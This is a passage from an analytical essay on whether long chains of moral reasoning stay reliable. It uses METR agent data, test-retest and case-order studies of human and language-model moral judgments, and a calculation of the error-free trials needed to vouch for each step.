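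Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's records, which include repeated runs. In the main analyses, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In METR's first dataset, the evidence pointed to a rising risk for the five leading models. Results from the second dataset were less clear. Three of the five leading models with enough data showed a rising risk when Zhao compared only runs that started at different times, but none of the ten leading models did when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

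These conclusions depend on assumptions that we can't confirm from the records. Runs of the same task must be independent once we allow for its difficulty, and long tasks must be as hard per minute as short ones. If long tasks contain problems that are harder for an AI than their human times suggest, the result would look the same as a rising risk. The test also treats a long task as a short one that continues, although METR never stopped a task halfway to check the agent's progress. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and Zhao reports checking it personally, but independent confirmation would be welcome.

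METR's curves do not yet show whether an agent's risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as it works through a task.

### What carries over to moral chains

The machine experiments show that length alone is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models when the steps are easy and the rule is clear. A model that can add two thousand numbers could presumably apply a principle about population size ninety times. As with the Towers of Hanoi, though, doing so would not be evidence that the principle is true.

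In the running sum, adding the eightieth number is about as hard as adding the first. Moral steps often get harder, because each one takes the judge further from cases she knows. A constant error rate in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that the rate stays constant in a moral chain from A to Z. A rising rate in arithmetic is a more useful warning, since the judge in a moral chain has to handle the same length and conversation history, as well as unfamiliar cases.

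Self-conditioning also means something different in ethics. While a wrong total gives a model no reason to get the next addition wrong, a wrong ruling can give a court a reason to rule the same way again, because people have planned their affairs around it and would reasonably complain if the court treated their case differently. If a court copied the models that ignore their earlier answers, it would have to reopen every precedent whenever a new case arrived, and nobody could rely on the law. A philosopher working alone can go back to the settled case and derive the latest result afresh. This protects her from copying an earlier slip, but not from a false principle that she uses each time.

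Repeated runs are less informative for the same reason. Zhao's test requires knowing which runs succeeded, but for a moral chain we usually know only whether the runs agreed. In the earlier example where the principle fails only at step 32, a judge who relied on that principle would give the same answers however often we repeated the test.

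## How reliable a single moral step is: evidence from people and models

The running example assumes that each moral step is right 99% of the time. Measuring how often people or models actually get a step right requires an answer key, which most disputed moral steps lack. Researchers can still estimate a minimum error rate, usually by asking one judge the same question twice or by asking several judges. They might find that a judge is wrong at least 5% of the time, for example, but not how much higher the true rate is.

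### What researchers can measure without an answer key

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. She has a usual answer to each case and departs from it by chance with probability e. If she judges a case twice, her verdicts differ if she slips the first time but not the second, or the second time but not the first. Each of these has probability e(1 − e), so the share of verdicts she reverses is

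f = 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2. A judge who errs 1% of the time reverses about 2% of her verdicts.

This captures only the random part of her error rate, because giving the same wrong answer every time produces no reversals. If her usual answer is wrong in a share b of cases, her full error rate is e + b(1 − 2e). With e at 1% and b at 5%, she is wrong 5.9% of the time but reverses only 2% of her verdicts.

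The formula also assumes that she slips equally often in every case. If some cases are close to a coin toss for her and she never wavers on the rest, her average slip rate is higher than the formula gives, though it can't exceed f.

Disagreement between judges gives a different minimum for their error rate. If a question has one right answer and 30% of judges dissent from the majority, at least 30% of the judges are wrong. If they all agree, the minimum is zero, even though they could all be wrong.

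Another approach is to grade the reasoning and ignore the verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, such as which considerations an answer should mention. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This was the intended result, but if each scenario has one right answer, half of those arguments reached the wrong one, so a high score doesn't show which conclusion is right.

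### People asked the same question twice

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that fewer participants would recognise the cases.

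About half the ratings changed, and 14% switched sides of the scale, with a range of 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than half the scale, so most of these people weren't just wavering near the midpoint. By the formula, a 14% reversal rate means a slip rate of at least 7.6%.

People who reverse a moral judgment may have found a good reason to change sides. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants to judge the dilemmas a third time, and 241 did so carefully enough to be included. If people had switched for good reasons, most of their new verdicts should have lasted. Instead, the odds of switching again were about five times as high for people who had already switched as for those who hadn't.

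Random slips would produce a similar pattern. When someone's two verdicts differ because of a slip, the slip is equally likely to be in the first or the second, so the chance of another reversal next time is 50%, whatever the slip rate. For someone who gave the same verdict twice, the chance of a reversal is about 8%. If all the reversals were slips, the odds of a reversal would be about eleven times as high for people who had already reversed as for those who hadn't. Comparing this with the published figure suggests that some of the changes may have lasted, but the comparison is rough because the published figure adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas. Only 16% of participants reported having changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

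The slips also seem to have been nearly independent across dilemmas. Of the 288 participants, 46% reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% two and 5% three or more. If the slips had been independent, the figures would have been 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. So the product rule looks reasonable for the random part of the error rate.

With an error rate of 7.6% per step, the chance of at least one mistake in a chain passes 10% at the second step and 50% at the ninth. That is probably too pessimistic for most chains, since these dilemmas set strong moral considerations against each other and most steps are meant to be easy. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked whether dilemmas are unusually unstable and found a correlation of 0.66 between people's first and second ratings, well within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 that earlier researchers had found for other moral questionnaires. But the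 correlation doesn't measure how often people would reverse their verdicts on easy cases.

The participants also judged each dilemma separately. In a chain, people must judge whether the verdict on one case carries over to the next, and they might be better or worse at that than at judging single cases.

### The order in which people see the cases

Experiments on the order of cases come closer to testing a step, because participants judge two related cases in a row. The best-known pair involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can flip a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it by pushing someone into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing, but those who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two acts alike. So whether people accept the step from one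 case to the other depends partly on which case they start from.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups, even though philosophers know these cases well. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. So a judge who relies on one principle throughout a chain may have chosen it partly because of the cases she happened to think about first.

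In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect of order. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, considered themselves experts on it, or said they had a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

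The same participants also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. They could choose between a programme that would save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In experiments like this, people tend to prefer the safe programme when the description counts the people saved, and the gamble when it counts the deaths, although the outcomes are identical. The philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than the others. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed the earlier findings about order.

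The order of cases affects legal decisions too, which is a problem for a system that builds on precedent. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people, mostly without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death cases. In one pair, a hospital patient wanted to end his life there so that his organs could save two others. He had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Of the participants who saw the multiple sclerosis case first, 61 out of 98 would have allowed it. Of those who saw the depression case first, 21 out of 101 would have allowed that one. If each case has a right answer, at least 38% of the first group and 21% of the second were wrong about the first case they saw, before order could have any influence.

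Across the five studies, changing the order of the two cases in each pair shifted verdicts on one case but left verdicts on the other about the same. Sometimes the verdicts that shifted moved further from the verdict on the preceding case, which a simple wish to be consistent would not explain.

An order effect can come from sound reasoning. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* describes a "transfer effect", in which people apply a principle they used in one scenario to the next, as someone following a chain is supposed to do. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* discusses Kumar and Campbell, who cite order effects as evidence that people change their moral opinions by reasoning about consistency. But even if people learn something from the first case, those who see the second case first judge it without having learned that. If the second case has a right answer, one of the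 two groups gets it wrong more often than the other.

### Models asked twice, and asked differently

Researchers can ask a language model the same question as often as they like without it remembering its earlier answers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

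Each model judged every post three times. We can estimate its slip rate, e, from how often the three answers aren't all the same, which for yes-or-no verdicts has probability 3e(1 − e). The estimates are approximate because the models had more than two options, and they are low if a model slips more often on some posts than on others. The table compares these estimates with the figure for people and gives the chain length that each slip rate would allow if there were no other errors.

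| Judge | Verdicts that varied | Estimated slip rate | Steps with all of them right, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.4% | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 14 |
| People, six dilemmas | 14% | 7.6% | 8 |

The table shows that none of these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, was consistent enough to be right 99% of the time on this kind of case. It doesn't show that the models were better judges than the people, because the two groups judged different cases and a model can give the same answer every time without judging well.

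Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed the posts in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. They consider this largely within the variation they found by repeating the question. That seems right for DeepSeek but not for GPT-4.1. They compared the verdict on each edited post with the majority of three verdicts on the original. Random slips alone would make a single new answer differ from that majority only about a third to two-thirds as often as the three original answers differed among themselves. For GPT-4.1, that would be 1% to 3% of verdicts, but surface edits changed 7.3%.

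Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed far more verdicts, 24.3% on average. If both versions describe the same facts and have the same right answer, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong whenever they differ. The average error rate would then be at least half of 24.3%, or about 12%. However, the way people tell their own stories may be evidence about them, which a neutral account removes. Even so, repeating the same version would not have shown how much the verdicts depended on point of view.

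The wording of the task mattered about as much. In a sample of posts whose text was left unchanged, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more stable. In a further test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B changed 26.9% of its verdicts on posts with surface edits, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for three other models. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.5% above. The sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so fragile kinds, such as "no one at fault", were more common in it than on the forum. The figures also seem to reflect changes between prompt formats, not between the original and edited posts.

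All these figures measure inconsistency. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't treat any verdict as correct, so a model that always blamed the narrator would have scored perfectly on consistency.

### Instant answers and longer reasoning

In a May 2026 preprint, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered three times with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and three times with more reasoning.

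Turning reasoning up changed the majority verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within a single mode, a model's three answers differed in at most 7 of the 100 scenarios. Both results measure inconsistency, and both are hard to compare across models because some models ran at a setting meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible, and because average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

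The models disagreed in 21 scenarios when they answered instantly. Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so the concentration of disagreement there is not a finding. Reasoning reduced the disagreement slightly, but the effect could be due to chance. In four scenarios where all five models had agreed, reasoning led one of them to give a different answer.

We can get a minimum error rate from this disagreement. In the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. A four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four, so there must have been about fifteen four-to-one splits and six three-to-two splits. That makes 27 minority verdicts out of 500. If every scenario has a right answer, the five models were therefore wrong at least 5.4% of the time on average. At that rate, a chain of more than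 twelve steps would probably contain a mistake. Many of the disputed scenarios, such as torture to find a ticking bomb, are also disputed by philosophers, so the rate should be lower for easy steps.

The study's most useful test for moral chains, and one of its smallest, used ten pairs of scenarios that described the same situation in different words, so the verdict on one should carry over to the other. This is about as easy as a moral step can be. Counting each model in each mode separately, the models gave mismatched verdicts in 6 of 100 comparisons. With only ten pairs, the true failure rate could be much lower or higher than 6%.

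### Moral questions in several stages

Two other studies followed models through a series of moral questions or stages of reasoning. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 3,302 dilemmas that each escalate over five stages. In one, you find a wallet when you badly need money. Then a stranger who doesn't seem to recognise the wallet claims it, and finally he threatens you with a knife. Nine models, including GPT-4o, worked through the dilemmas, and at each stage they could see the earlier stages and the choices they had made.

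Wu and colleagues sorted the choices by the value each one served, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and counted how often models chose each value. A score of 0 means a model chose the value half the time, and 0.5 means it always did. The strength of these preferences shifted over the five stages. Gemini's score for fairness, for example, rose from 0.03 to 0.18. Most preferences kept the same direction, but Claude went from choosing sanctity slightly more than half the time to slightly less than half.

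These shifts don't measure error or inconsistency, because each stage adds a new conflict, and a threat with a knife is a good reason to choose differently. In a chain, by contrast, each step is meant to carry a result over to a similar case.

Wu and colleagues also report that some models' values were not transitive, but DeepSeek's choices fit a consistent ranking, with care first, sanctity second and fairness third. It chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57% and care over fairness only 52%. Even a cycle in such averages could arise without any inconsistency, since the comparisons come from different dilemmas.

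The other study, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, March 2026), looked at stages of reasoning about a single case. The researchers asked three models to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from several perspectives and then reach a judgment. Another model labelled each stage with the ethical theory it relied on most, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics. The main theory changed from one stage to the next 55% to 58% of the time.

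The labels exaggerate how much the models switched between moral theories. The labelling model divided 100 points among five theories, and the top theory typically averaged between 24 and 29 points, not far above an equal share of 20, so a small change in emphasis could count as a switch. Models were also about as accurate when they switched at every stage (61.8%) as when they kept to one theory (63.8%). In a smaller experiment, making models use a single theory lowered their accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. So a judge who appeals to different theories along a chain isn't necessarily less reliable than one who sticks to the same theory.

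Unlike the other three model studies, this one also measured error, because its cases came from data sets with answer keys. GPT-5 chose the more moral of two actions in 98.8% of 400 short stories, close to the 99% in the running example. On another data set, where models rated behaviour on a five-point scale, none of the three models matched the answer key more than 57% of the time. The stories are more like a chain's easy steps than the ratings are, though Huang and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the stories during training.

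GPT-5's 98.8% accuracy corresponds to about five mistakes in 400 stories, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 2.9% for its true error rate. If it made independent errors at the same rate in a chain of ninety steps, its chance of getting every step right could be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

None of these four studies varies the length of a moral chain while keeping the kind of step the same. Researchers could do this by building chains of five, ten and twenty steps that start and end at settled cases. Since the correct final answers would be known, they could check whether accuracy falls as quickly as the per-step error rate predicts.

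### How many trials it would take

The judge needs a per-step reliability of about 99.88% to have a 90% chance of reaching Z without a mistake. Suppose we test her on steps with known answers and she gets all of them right. To be 95% confident that her reliability is at least p, we need enough trials that a judge with a reliability of p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score. The number of trials N must satisfy p^N ≤ 0.05, or

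N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For ninety steps, this comes to about 2,560 trials without an error. The table gives the numbers for shorter chains and for a less demanding standard, assuming independent errors.

| Steps in the chain | Error-free trials for a 90% chance that all are right | Error-free trials for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 143 | 22 |
| 10 | 285 | 44 |
| 90 | 2,559 | 389 |

If she makes one mistake during the test, she needs about 4,050 trials in all to meet the same standard for ninety steps. To have a good chance of passing, she must be much more reliable than the standard requires. A judge who errs once in 10,000 steps would get through 2,560 trials without a mistake 77% of the time, while one who only just meets the standard would do so 5% of the time.

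The answer key has to be even more accurate than the judge. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a perfect judge will be marked wrong two or three times on average in 2,560 trials, and has only an 8% chance of a perfect score. If people reverse their verdicts on these cases anywhere near as often as they did on the dilemmas, a key based on one person's verdicts would be far too unreliable.

Testing a person only for random slips doesn't require an answer key. If she is equally likely to slip in every case, about 1,280 pairs of repeated judgments without a reversal would be enough to show that her slip rate is below 0.12%. The test would not detect errors she makes consistently.

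The trials must also resemble the steps in the chain. The dog story has five different kinds of step, so we would need 143 trials of each kind, or 715 in all, to be 95% confident that the judge is reliable enough at each kind. That is feasible, because there are plenty of settled cases about promises, injured animals and unpaid debts. The comparisons between A and Z are harder to test, because those with an agreed answer are all near A. Even 2,560 of them would show only that the judge is reliable enough for the first few steps.
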